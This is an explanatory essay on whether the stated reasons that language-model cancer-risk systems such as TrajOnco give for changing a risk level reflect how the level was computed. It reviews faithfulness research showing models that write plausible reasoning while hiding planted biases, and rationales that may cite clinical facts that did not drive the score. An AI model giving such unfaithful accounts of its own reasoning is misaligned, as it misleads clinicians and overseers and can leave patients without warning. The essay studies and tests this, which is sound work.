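# Do the reasons language models give for changing a patient's risk level reflect how the level was computed?

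## What a stated reason for a risk change can and cannot show

An electronic health record is the digital file that clinics and hospitals keep on a patient. It contains basic facts like date of birth and sex, and dated entries for diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, procedures, and observations such as weight or smoking status. After a decade or two, it can be too long for a doctor to read before an appointment.

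Researchers have started using large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, to estimate from these records how likely a patient is to develop a particular disease. Some systems work through the record in stages, starting with the oldest entries. At each stage the model assigns a risk level, such as low, moderate or high, and writes a short reason for it in ordinary prose, called the rationale. A change of level between two stages is a transition, which is either an upgrade to a higher level or a downgrade to a lower one. *TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built to detect cancer early.

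A rationale makes a risk level look more trustworthy, but it does not alone establish why the model changed the level. A doctor who reads about smoking, a cough and a date, in the sort of sentence a colleague might write, naturally supposes that the model changed the level because of the smoking and the cough, and may be right.

### One patient, four questions

In an invented example, a model estimates a 66-year-old woman's risk of lung cancer by reading her record in two parts. The first part, which runs to the end of 2022, contains treatment for high blood pressure, some routine blood tests and nothing about tobacco. The model assigns a low risk level. The second part, covering 2023 and 2024, is much longer, mostly because she had physiotherapy for a bad knee every week or two. It also contains a March 2023 observation that she smokes a pack a day, and a cough her doctor recorded in October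 and December 2024. The model raises the level to moderate and gives this rationale: "Risk upgraded from low to moderate. 66-year-old active smoker with a cough recorded in October and December 2024."

One can ask four different things about that rationale:

- Are its facts in the record?
- Is it medically sound?
- Does it convince the person reading it?
- Does it describe what produced the level?

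Anyone with the patient's record can check whether it contains the facts cited in the rationale. Her age, the smoking and both dates match the record, so the rationale has what we can call record support. Judging whether it is medically sound takes some expertise, but it is easy here because Zeng and colleagues list advanced age, smoking and chronic cough among the known risk factors and early symptoms of lung cancer. One could test whether the rationale is convincing by showing it to twenty doctors, and most would probably find it so.

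Now suppose the model changed her risk level because of the record's length. The second part is long, the model tends to give long records a higher level, and it would have done the same if she had never smoked. This defect is plausible because ill people see doctors more often, so longer records are associated with disease, and a system could do tolerably well by relying on length alone. Zeng and colleagues tested a related possibility by grouping patients by how often they had visited a doctor over five years, and found similar accuracy in every group. That makes visit frequency a less likely explanation of their system's overall performance, but it doesn't show what determined a given patient's level.

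If length did move the level, the rationale would still match the record, be medically sound and persuade the doctors, because she does smoke and smoking does raise the risk of lung cancer. But it would not correctly describe what produced the level. A model could write about smoking even if smoking had no effect on the level, because a language model produces text that fits what came before. A sentence about smoking fits a record that mentions a pack a day and a level that has just risen to moderate.

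A wrong rationale would mislead doctors about other patients. A doctor who accepts the rationale will expect a lifelong non-smoker with the same bad knee to stay at low risk, and a heavy smoker who avoids doctors to be rated moderate or above. If the model responds to the length of the file, both expectations are wrong. The second error is the dangerous one because the smoker, whose file is short, gets no warning.

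A stated reason can also describe accurately how the level was computed and still be medically unsound or contain a false claim about the patient. If a model raises the level because a record is long, "Risk upgraded because this record is long" is an accurate description but a very bad medical reason. A model might also misread an entry about the patient's husband, conclude that she smokes, and raise her level for that reason. Its rationale would correctly describe why the level changed, even though she doesn't smoke. A good result on one of the four questions therefore doesn't answer the others.

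### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for evaluating explanations of a language model's output come from Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They complain that researchers often confuse the two, or measure one while appearing to report the other.

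They give the example of a program with an extra component that learned to write explanations from ones written by people. Training makes this component sound more like a person explaining a decision, but nothing in the training ties what it writes to how the rest of the program reached the decision, so its explanations can be plausible without being faithful. They also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation to be how the model reasoned. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all, because the judge will act on it. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) extend this warning to biomedicine in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*. They add that people tend to explain the behaviour of others by ascribing beliefs and intentions to them,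 and that doing this with a model can produce an account that is satisfying but wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even expert readers cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. People asked to rate an explanation therefore report how plausible it is, whatever the rating is called. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to grading explanations against ones written by experts, because experts describe how the decision should be made, whereas a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision has to describe the mistake.

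Showing that explanations improve users' decisions does not show that they reflect how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a deliberately absurd system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

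Careful reading cannot confirm that a rationale is faithful, but it can sometimes expose an unfaithful one, for instance when every reason given points to low risk and the level is high.

### Why the tests change something

"The level rose because she smokes" is a claim about cause, and it has consequences for cases other than the one at hand. If it is true, then changing the smoking and leaving everything else alone should change the level, at least when smoking was decisive. The way to find out is to make the change and run the model again. For the 66-year-old smoker, two edits would separate the candidate explanations:

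| Version of the record | Level if smoking moved the model | Level if length moved the model |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | moderate | moderate |
| Smoking entry altered to "never smoked", same length | low | moderate |
| Physiotherapy visits removed, smoking entry kept | moderate | low |

The two models behave identically on the unedited record and can produce the same rationale word for word, so that output alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Their behavior differs on the edited records.

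Jacovi and Goldberg describe a general version of this test, called erasure. The experimenter deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and expects the decision to change, or deletes the parts it marks as unimportant and expects the decision to stay the same. Experimenters can also alter the model instead of the input. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) train a model further to make it unlearn one step of its stated reasoning, then check whether its answer changes.

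Erasure results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Erasure assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. It often fails in real records. If the woman also has a prescription for nicotine patches, a model that relies heavily on smoking may return the same level without the smoking entry. If the level does fall, the smoking entry mattered, but the cough or the length may have mattered too. The same model can also return different levels for the same record, so a single changed output could be chance.

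An explanation in words is always a simplification, so a determined experimenter will nearly always find some input on which it goes wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that judging a whole method "faithful" or "unfaithful" is of little use, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is, for which tasks and for which inputs. For example, a system's rationales might be a good guide to its behaviour on short records and a poor one on long records, a difference that a single pass or fail would not show.

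### Two early experiments

Experiments in 2023 confirmed the suspicion that language models' explanations can be unfaithful. They studied "chain of thought", the practice of having a model write out reasoning step by step before it answers a question. Because the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a rationale written after the risk level.

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added irrelevant cues to prompts. In one test, the prompt began with worked multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". Models then chose (A) more often on a new question and wrote reasoning to support it without mentioning the pattern. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Turpin co-wrote, shows how plausible such reasoning can look.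 OpenAI's GPT-3.5 reasoned that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants when it was asked without a hint, but when a hint pointed to a different answer, it reasoned that oil breaks down and leaves plants with more nutrients. Chua and colleagues checked 1,040 answers that had followed a planted bias, and for most kinds of bias, no answer mentioned it. When the bias was a user suggesting an answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time.

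In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning rather than the question. They cut the reasoning off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gave the same answer without most of its reasoning, the missing part had little effect on that answer. In a companion test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning. One question described an imaginary people, 30% of whom owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning, the model used the altered figure and reached a different, wrong answer, so in that case its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

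Results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On three sets of school-level science questions, the written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The model seems to have relied on its written steps for problems it could not solve without them, but mostly not for easy questions. Larger models tended to rely on them less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues caution that they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning, so each test could only rule out one way in which the written reasoning might be unfaithful.

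These models are now old, and results from newer ones are mixed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictory reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted bias, and found it in about 13% of question pairs for the worst model and 0.04% for the best. When hints are planted, models still often fail to acknowledge them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models and found that the rates at which they acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

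Zaman and Srivastava dispute what such counts mean. They argue that every explanation leaves things out, so a missing influence may show only that the explanation is incomplete. The objection has some force. If smoking and record length both raised the 66-year-old's risk level, a rationale that mentions only smoking is partly true, and doctors routinely give explanations like that. But the objection fails if smoking made no difference, because the rationale then cites something that did not affect the level.

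### Reasoning on the page

Medicine already has instruments for scoring written clinical reasoning, which evaluators could apply to a model's rationales. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) review these instruments, along with newer tests designed for models, in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They define clinical reasoning, roughly, as the process of combining and updating information over time to form, revise and justify a view of the patient's problem and a defensible plan. They say that evaluators of a model's output score *expressed* clinical reasoning, the reasoning that shows in the response. Scoring it does not establish whether the response reflects how the model produced it.

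The older instruments were made for trainees. IDEA scores medical students' admission notes on four parts: the case summary, the list of possible diagnoses, the explanation of the reasoning, and the alternatives considered. A revised version, R-IDEA, keeps the same four parts. The Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART) also covers metacognition, meaning trainees' awareness of their own uncertainty and changes of mind.

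All of them assume that what trainees write or say is a meaningful account of what they thought. They more or less have to, because a teacher scores a note to improve the thinking behind it, and feedback on the note is useful only if the note resembles that thinking. With a trainee the assumption is usually fair, and the teacher can check it by asking a follow-up question or by watching whether the trainee applies the same reasoning to the next patient. But people also rationalise, and Jiang and colleagues consider the assumption strained even for human authors and much shakier for a language model. They also point out that the metacognitive part of ART works only if the speaker is sincerely describing their own uncertainty.

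Better scoring does not solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues report that agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.53 and 0.64 for the parts of IDEA and 0.84 for R-IDEA. Raters using R-IDEA therefore see the same qualities in the same note more consistently. But two raters could agree completely that the 66-year-old's rationale is clear and well supported even if the length of her record had determined her risk level.

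Jiang and colleagues sort clinical reasoning into six dimensions, including how well a response represents the patient's problem, how it handles time, and how it expresses uncertainty. They find that faithfulness is the most weakly covered of the six. In the clinical literature, they identified only one study that tested faithfulness by intervention, which removed steps from a model's reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. They found none that did so for free-text reasoning about a patient's record over time. Their search was not exhaustive. One reviewer screened the sources, selected them by judgement as the work progressed, and kept no complete log of the searches, so the count of one is best treated as a minimum. The finding that faithfulness is weakly covered is more secure, because the scoring tools assess the written text, and a model can write a complete and correct rationale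 that played no part in setting the risk level.

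## TrajOnco: a cancer-risk system that explains each change of level

TrajOnco reads a patient's record and estimates how likely the patient is to develop a particular cancer within a year. Zeng and colleagues tested it on 15 types of cancer, using records from Truveta, a company that pools de-identified data from more than 30 health systems in the United States. It extends *Traj-CoA* (2025), an earlier system for lung cancer alone that used nearly the same written instructions, or prompts. Both systems run an existing language model several times per patient with different prompts, and neither needs training on patients whose outcomes are known. Both papers print the prompts in full, which shows what the model had to write and in what order.

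### From record to score

TrajOnco uses dated entries for conditions, observations, laboratory results, medications and procedures, but not doctors' notes or imaging reports. A program first converts the record to XML, a text format that encloses each item in labelled tags. The XML lists the patient's birth date, sex, ethnicity and race, then the entries in date order.

The program then cuts this text into segments of at most 16,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). It keeps entries from the same date together where it can. If the entries for one date exceed the limit, it splits them and repeats the date on each piece. Splitting the text helps because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. *Traj-CoA* tested different segment sizes with the total length fixed at 80,000 tokens. Predictions were best with segments of 8,000 tokens and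 worst with segments of 2,000, probably because early details disappeared as the model summarised its own summaries up to 40 times.

A worker agent handles each segment. Each worker is a new run of the same model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The first worker reads the first segment and writes a summary, a list of events that might be relevant to the cancer, a risk level (low, moderate or high), and its reasoning. Each later worker receives the next segment and the previous worker's whole output, then updates that output.

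Zeng and colleagues found that important early events could get lost along this chain, so they added a long-term memory, a running list of dated events. Each worker sees the last ten entries and adds any new events, including those of doubtful relevance. After the last segment, a manager agent reads the final worker's output and the whole memory. It then writes an account of how the patient's risk changed over time, a final list of events, a score from 1 to 10, and a justification.

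With L for the memory, the updates are:

```
Sᵢ, Eᵢ = Wᵢ(I_W, Sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, L[−k:])
L ← L ⊕ Eᵢ
O = M(I_M, S_C, L)
```

Here cᵢ is the i-th segment, and Wᵢ is the worker that reads it. I_W stands for the worker's instructions, Sᵢ₋₁ for the previous worker's output, and L[−k:] for the last k entries in the memory, where k is 10. The worker returns a new output Sᵢ and new events Eᵢ, which the program appends to the list, as shown by ⊕. M is the manager, I_M its instructions, C the number of segments, and O the final output.

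The record appears only in the first line, as cᵢ, and each segment appears once. The worker on the fifth segment gets information about the first four only from what earlier workers wrote, and the manager never receives the record. If a worker leaves a 2015 diagnosis out of both its summary and the memory, that diagnosis can affect the final score only indirectly, for instance through the level that worker gave.

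The manager also receives only the last worker's output. Unless that output mentions the earlier risk levels, the manager must infer from events how the risk changed, and its account may not match the levels the workers gave.

### The level comes before its reason

For every segment after the first, the prompt asks for a single JSON object, which is a block of labelled fields, and nothing outside it. The fields come in this order:

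1. an updated summary of the whole history
2. new risk factors or clinical events, each with a date and a note on how it may relate to the cancer
3. an analysis of changes and trends over time
4. the updated risk level
5. the reasoning for that level

The worker's reasoning has to connect the new information, the memory and the trends to "the change (or lack thereof) in risk". This instruction is written as if those things explain the change, so a worker that follows it will name a clinical fact whenever the risk level rises, whatever caused the rise. The prompt also restricts the worker to clinical matters, so a worker that followed it would leave out the length of the record even if the length had raised the level.

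GPT-4.1-mini, like most language models, writes from left to right. It chooses each token on the basis of its input and the tokens it has already written, and it cannot go back. Let x be everything the worker receives, a the summary, events and trend analysis, ℓ the level, and r the reasoning. The model produces them in sequence, with probability

```
P(a, ℓ, r | x) = P(a | x) × P(ℓ | x, a) × P(r | x, a, ℓ)
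```

The middle term, which gives the probability of each level, doesn't contain r, so the reasoning text cannot have caused the level it accompanies. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about any prompt that asks for the conclusion first, because the model commits to an answer before it has written the reasoning that would inform it. The last term contains ℓ, so the level can shape the reasoning. If the model had happened to write "high" instead of "moderate", it would probably have justified "high".

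This argument assumes that the model follows the order in the prompt, as models generally do and as the sample output in *Traj-CoA* does. The reasoning could still be correct. For the 66-year-old smoker, the smoking entry could have raised the level and then led the model to write about smoking.

It also doesn't show that the model assigned the level without any reasoning. The summary, the events and the trend analysis come before the level and could have influenced it. They also contain clinical interpretation, since the worker has to note how each event may relate to the cancer. If the trend analysis for the 66-year-old included a remark about a recurring cough in a smoker, that remark could have helped to raise her level. Those fields are the first place to look for written reasoning that affected the level.

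The reasoning can also affect later levels, because the next worker reads it. Suppose the length of the woman's record raised her level, but the worker attributed the increase to her smoking. If she had a third segment, the next worker would read that smoking had raised her risk and might keep the level at moderate because of that false explanation.

The manager's prompt has the same order, with the narrative and events first, then the score, then its justification. *Traj-Evolve* (Zeng, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that keeps this order and also gives the manager the outcomes of similar past patients. TrajOnco's developers also tried GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. These models reason in a separate text before they answer, so some reasoning does precede the level, but it isn't the rationale a doctor would read. Their predictions were not substantially better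 than GPT-4.1-mini's.

If the last two fields were swapped, the reasoning could influence the level, but it might not. Lanham and colleagues found that models often gave the same answer without most of the reasoning they had written beforehand. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared the two orders directly, and explaining first did not improve the measured faithfulness of the explanations.

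The order may not matter much for accuracy either. In a fact-checking experiment in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), Meta's LLaMA 3.1 was right 72.5% of the time when it wrote its justification first and 69.7% when it gave its verdict first. Alibaba's Qwen3 did slightly better with the verdict first, at 89.5% against 88.0%. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that weaker models did much worse on mathematical problems when they had to fill in a JSON form before they had finished reasoning, but their performance recovered when they could reason freely first. TrajOnco's earlier fields leave some room for reasoning, so the order may reduce its accuracy only slightly.

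Researchers disagree about how much a reason written after the answer is worth. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model has no access to information about how it made a prediction, so its explanations are unlikely to be introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and finds that models' explanations of themselves do help. A rationale written too late to affect the risk level could still pass this test. For example, doctors who had read the smoker's rationale might be better at guessing what level TrajOnco would give a similar non-smoker than doctors who had not. Zeng and colleagues report no such test of TrajOnco.

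### Predictions and case studies

For each type of cancer, Zeng and colleagues compared 500 patients who later had it (cases) with 500 who did not (controls), matched by sex and ten-year age group. The cases' records stopped a year before diagnosis, and the controls' records stopped a year before a randomly chosen visit. They measured success by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

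TrajOnco's AUROC ranged from 0.64 for colorectal cancer to 0.80 for liver cancer. On a lung cancer benchmark it reached 0.785, against 0.765 for the same model reading the whole record at once. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, did slightly better at 0.796 after training and tuning on more than 330,000 other patients. Zeng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM framework predicts one-year risk across multiple cancers*, reported 0.73 for logistic regression, a simpler trained method. These are good results for a system with no training on the task, but they are not evidence about its reasons, because a method can score this well without giving any, as XGBoost did.

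A doctor can't learn much about an individual rationale from outcomes either. Alipour, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot chain-of-agents framework*, ran TrajOnco on 500 lung cancer cases and 125,000 unmatched controls, a ratio close to the real one. Its AUROC was 0.871, against 0.925 for XGBoost. At the threshold they chose, it flagged 77% of the cases, but only 1.7% of the patients it flagged were cases, because lung cancer in any one year is rare. A doctor using it would therefore read dozens of high-score rationales for every patient who went on to have the disease.

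The main illustration of TrajOnco's reasoning is one patient's record from 2012 to 2020. In October 2012 an entry confirmed that the patient was still smoking, and the risk level rose to moderate. In April 2016 several lung nodules appeared, along with mild chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, and the level rose to high. Zeng and colleagues present this as a demonstration of clinical reasoning. The upgrades came at medically sensible moments, which is some evidence that the smoking and the nodules mattered. But the record was also getting longer and the patient older, and each worker received the previous level. We can't separate these influences with only one patient and no altered copy of the record for comparison.

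Alipour and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the early level was low and the rationale cited tobacco exposure. So the same kind of fact can accompany a low level in one account and an upgrade in another. Alipour and colleagues add that the manager's rationale linked "each component of the score" to dated events, so that a reader could trace the reasoning back to the record. The dates let a reader check the facts, but the score is a single whole number with no components, and the prompt has the manager write it before the rationale.

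Two patients in *Traj-CoA* show how easily a good reason can be given for either a high or a low score. The manager gave 8 out of 10 to an elderly former smoker with COPD, shortness of breath and chest pain, reasoning that her symptoms could come from her existing conditions but could also indicate lung cancer. It gave 3 out of 10 to a woman in her early 70s who had a long history of heavy smoking, COPD, a persistent cough, breathlessness and chest pain, and who was later diagnosed with lung cancer. It reasoned that her symptoms came from her existing conditions.

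The scans may account for the difference. The former smoker's X-ray showed a non-specific abnormality, whereas the other woman's recent imaging showed nothing suspicious and a pneumonia that was clearing. *Traj-CoA* concludes from this case and two other missed cancers that the system relies too heavily on recent benign scans. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from reading the charts and the model's outputs. Running the system again without the reassuring scan in the second woman's record would have tested it.

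### What the GPT-5 judge compared

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the quality of the written output. It compared TrajOnco's output with that of the single-run version on five criteria and picked a winner or declared a tie. Judge models can favour whichever answer comes first, so the team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

| Criterion | TrajOnco preferred | Single run preferred |
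|---|---|---|
| Temporal reasoning | 68% | 23% |
| Completeness and detail | 64% | 33% |
| Clinical reasoning | 54% | 43% |

TrajOnco also won more often than it lost on clarity and on clinical correctness, and its advantage grew with the length of the record.

The judge's prompt contained the two outputs and the patient's true diagnosis, but not the patient's record. GPT-5 could therefore compare the texts' clarity, detail, chronological order and coherence as medical arguments, but could not check whether the events they described had happened. An invented scan with an exact date would have counted in a text's favour unless something else in the outputs contradicted it. The completeness criterion was whether the system used all the relevant data without omitting critical factors. No judge can determine that without seeing the data, so in practice GPT-5 could only reward the text that mentioned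 more.

The judge also received the diagnosis, and all the patients in this comparison went on to have lung cancer, so a text that argued strongly for high risk agreed with the known answer. Some of TrajOnco's advantage may come from stating the risk more strongly. Including controls would have shown whether the judge still preferred TrajOnco's reasoning when the right answer was low risk.

The same problem affects training in *Traj-Evolve*. Zeng and colleagues had the system produce several outputs per patient and trained it on those with a score of at least 6 for a case or at most 4 for a control. Because this filter uses only the score, it can keep outputs with faulty reasoning. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that a correct prediction doesn't guarantee correct intermediate reasoning, although they also say that the filter leaves only logically sound and clinically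 accurate reasoning. The AUROC rose from 0.81 for Traj-CoA to 0.86 for the full system, which also used past patients, and a judge model preferred the new outputs in 69% of comparisons. Both results could have occurred without the reasons becoming more faithful.

### An audit of 113 events

A medical doctor and a doctoral student in biomedical informatics checked some of TrajOnco's output against the records. Zeng and colleagues drew 30 patients at random from the test sets for the 15 cancers, and the system had identified 113 events in these patients as related to cancer. The two reviewers independently marked each event as correct or inaccurate. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion and judged 102 events (90%) correct.

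Five of the eleven errors were about timing. Typically, the system called an event new when the record already contained it. The other six were errors of interpretation. In one, the system referred to a fasting glucose test although the record didn't say the patient had fasted. In others, it said a finding suggested disease progression when a benign explanation was also possible.

Zeng and colleagues consider these errors too minor to undermine the summaries. That may be fair, but timing errors matter more when the system explains a change in risk level. If an old finding appears as new, an upgrade can seem to have a cause when nothing about the patient has changed. A doctor who reads "new lung nodule" will also respond differently from one who knows the nodule has been there for four years.

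The sample is small. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for 102 out of 113 runs from about 83% to 94%, and even that is too narrow because it treats the events as independent. The 113 events came from only 30 patients, and events from the same patient share a record and a chain of summaries, so one early misreading can affect several of them. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of events per patient (about 3.8) and ρ is the correlation between events from the same patient.

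Zeng and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.2, the 113 events would carry as much information as about 73 independent ones, and the interval would be 81% to 95%. If it were 1, each patient's events would be either all correct or all wrong, so the 113 events would carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval would be 75% to 97%. The paper also doesn't report how many patients had an error. The 11 errors could be spread across as many as 11 of the 30 patients, so the share of patients with a fully accurate list may be well below 90%.

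The audit measured how often the records supported the events that TrajOnco listed. The annotators did not search the records for events it had missed, so a system that listed one obvious fact per patient could score 100%. They also did not assess the workers' reasons for transitions, which add the claim that the facts changed the risk. Zeng and colleagues later had GPT-5 summarise the transition reasons for the lung cancer patients, but this was not a check of the reasons.

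The researchers also did not remove a cited event from a record to see whether the score changed. The closest test was an ablation in *Traj-CoA* that removed the whole memory, after which the AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.748. This drop could be due to chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation across five runs of the complete system (0.019) and the test set contained only 28 cases. At most, it suggests that the memory improves predictions on average. *Traj-CoA* acknowledges that its analysis describes what the important events look like, and that how the model combines them needs further study.

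### Could record length be moving the score?

The length of a patient's record could plausibly affect the risk level TrajOnco assigns, but it would not appear in the rationales. In the lung cancer group, the median case had 4.7 years of records and 26,400 tokens, while the median control had 2.6 years and 11,500 tokens. Illness probably explains some of the gap. The study's design probably does too, because a control's record stopped a year before a random visit, which could fall early in the patient's history.

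A longer record could raise a patient's score even if the model had no tendency to rate long texts higher. With segments of 16,000 tokens, a typical case needed at least two workers and a typical control only one. Each additional worker can raise the level and add events of doubtful relevance to the memory, which gives the manager a longer list of possible warning signs. A rationale could accurately cite several of those signs without showing that the list was long mainly because the record was long.

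However, record length alone cannot account for TrajOnco's performance. If record lengths in both groups roughly follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the published medians and quartiles imply that ranking the lung cancer patients by token count would give an AUROC of about 0.64. TrajOnco reached 0.785. The prostate cancer results also suggest that TrajOnco used more than length. Zeng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.74, one of the highest, even though cases and controls had similar amounts of text, with medians of 15,300 and 13,300 tokens. But the cases' records covered more years than the controls', 4.6 against 2.9.

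When Zeng and colleagues grouped lung cancer patients by visit frequency, the AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 in all four groups. If TrajOnco had told cases from controls mainly by how often they saw a doctor, it should have done much worse among patients with similar visit frequencies. The result is good evidence that it did not rely mainly on visit frequency.

The check can't show that visits had no effect on the score, because the AUROC depends only on how patients rank within a group. Suppose TrajOnco gave every patient in the group with the most visits two extra points just for having so many. As long as nobody reached the maximum of 10, their order would stay the same and so would the AUROC. But all their scores would be inflated, with rationales that attributed the extra points to clinical findings.

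Visit frequency is also only a rough proxy for record length. One visit may add two entries and another two hundred, so patients in the same group can have records of very different sizes. Grouping patients by token count or number of segments would have addressed length more directly, though it would also have missed points added to everyone in a group.

In another experiment, they gave TrajOnco only the most recent part of each record and raised the limit on its length from 2,000 to 256,000 tokens. The AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.789, which they attribute to richer information about the patient's history. But more than three quarters of both cases and controls had over 2,000 tokens, so at the lowest limit most records were the same length. Raising the limit restored both the older history and the difference in length, and either could have improved the ranking.

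*Traj-CoA*, a closely related system, offers a partial comparison. Its cases and controls had the same median span of 4.0 years, and their records differed less in length, with medians of about 61,000 and 52,000 tokens. It still reached an AUROC of 0.766, so such a system can make useful predictions without a large difference in record length. But Traj-CoA used a different model, Google's MedGemma, and its records included doctors' notes, so the result doesn't show how much length contributed to TrajOnco's scores or whether it caused any particular upgrade.

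## Summarising thousands of stated reasons with a second model

Each rationale covers one patient at one point in the record. To find out why TrajOnco's risk levels change across a group, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the rationales that TrajOnco's workers wrote for the lung cancer patients and summarise the main reasons for each kind of transition. They describe the result in an appendix and conclude from it that TrajOnco captures how lung cancer risk changes with age.

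GPT-5 summarised reasons that the workers wrote after they had chosen a risk level, so the summary is two steps away from the computation of the levels. It may misdescribe the stated reasons, and even a perfect summary would not show whether those reasons are faithful to the computation.

### Reasons for upgrades and downgrades

Most patients entered the record before the age of 70 at low or moderate risk. The share at high risk grew after 60, fastest between 65 and 75. These findings come from the levels themselves, which a program can count. The reasons come from GPT-5:

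| Transition | Reasons in GPT-5's summary |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate | Newly recorded risk factors such as smoking; lung abnormalities that were stable but suspicious enough to monitor |
| Low or moderate to high | Worsening chronic lung disease, worrying symptoms, new abnormalities on scans |
| Upgrades in older patients | Advanced age, chronic inflammation, several illnesses at once, lung abnormalities that persisted or grew |
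| High to moderate (older adults) | Clinical stability, no progression on scans, giving up smoking, better laboratory results |

A doctor would find nothing odd in this list, but stability appears in it as a reason for both raising and lowering the risk level, depending on the previous level. A stable abnormality can accompany a rise from low to moderate, and stability can also accompany a fall from high to moderate. This may be consistent, since both changes end at moderate and a stable nodule might well belong there.

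The upgrades in older patients are harder to interpret. According to GPT-5's summary, they often reflected accumulated risk, "even in the absence of acute new events". Without such events, the level may have risen because the patient was older and had been ill for longer, which is a legitimate medical reason, or because the record was longer. Record length is the most serious rival explanation for these upgrades, and a worker instructed to explain the level in clinical terms would probably write about accumulated illness whichever was the cause.

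Zeng and colleagues include a diagram whose bands show how many patients followed each path. They don't report how many rationales GPT-5 read, how many of them mentioned each reason, or whether anyone compared the summary with the rationales. They print other prompts, but not the one for this summary.

The published quartiles of record length imply that, with segments of at most 16,000 tokens, the 1,000 patients in the lung cancer test set needed at least 1,875 worker runs, each of which produced a rationale. A typical control needed only one worker, so that patient's risk level could not change. The summary therefore draws mostly on patients with long records, who more often went on to have cancer.

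### A separate analysis of themes

For the population-level results in the main part of the paper, Zeng and colleagues used a more structured method, modelled on *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), which sorts large collections of text by topic. *TopicGPT* first has a language model read a sample of documents and either give each one an existing topic or propose a new one. It then merges near-duplicate topics and removes rare ones. Next, a model assigns the remaining topics to every document and quotes a passage to support each assignment. If the model assigns an invalid topic, a program makes it try that document again. On Wikipedia articles, *TopicGPT*'s groups matched human categories better than those of an older statistical method, scoring 0.74 against 0.64 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

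TrajOnco's version keeps the two stages. GPT-5 read a random sample of documents and named the most common themes, then assigned those themes to every document, with "Other" for those that fitted none. A document was either a single cancer-related event or one patient's full list of events. For the patient lists, the prompt called for exactly five themes of three to eight words each, in order of frequency. GPT-5 had to derive them only from the events, without outside knowledge, although the prompt also named the type of cancer. Unlike the original, it didn't call for quotations, so a reader can't see which entry led GPT-5 to assign a theme to a patient.

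The lung cancer themes included advanced age, smoking, COPD, cough, lung nodules and anaemia, as well as normal scans and stable laboratory results. Metabolic problems and iron-deficiency anaemia were prominent among the colorectal cancer themes, and lung and bladder cancer shared themes related to smoking.

GPT-5 labelled each document separately, so this method produces counts, which the transition summary lacks. But it counts events, not reasons for transitions. The lung cancer themes also came only from patients who later had the disease, so they can't show whether TrajOnco cited smoking more often for cases than for controls. The top themes stayed similar when the researchers ended the records three years before diagnosis instead of one, even though TrajOnco generally became worse at telling cases from controls.

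### What disappears between the record and the summary

The audit of TrajOnco's events found that the workers altered some information when they wrote it down. For example, they recorded a finding with a possible benign explanation as a sign of progression. GPT-5 had only the workers' text to summarise, so it could not restore uncertainty they had left out.

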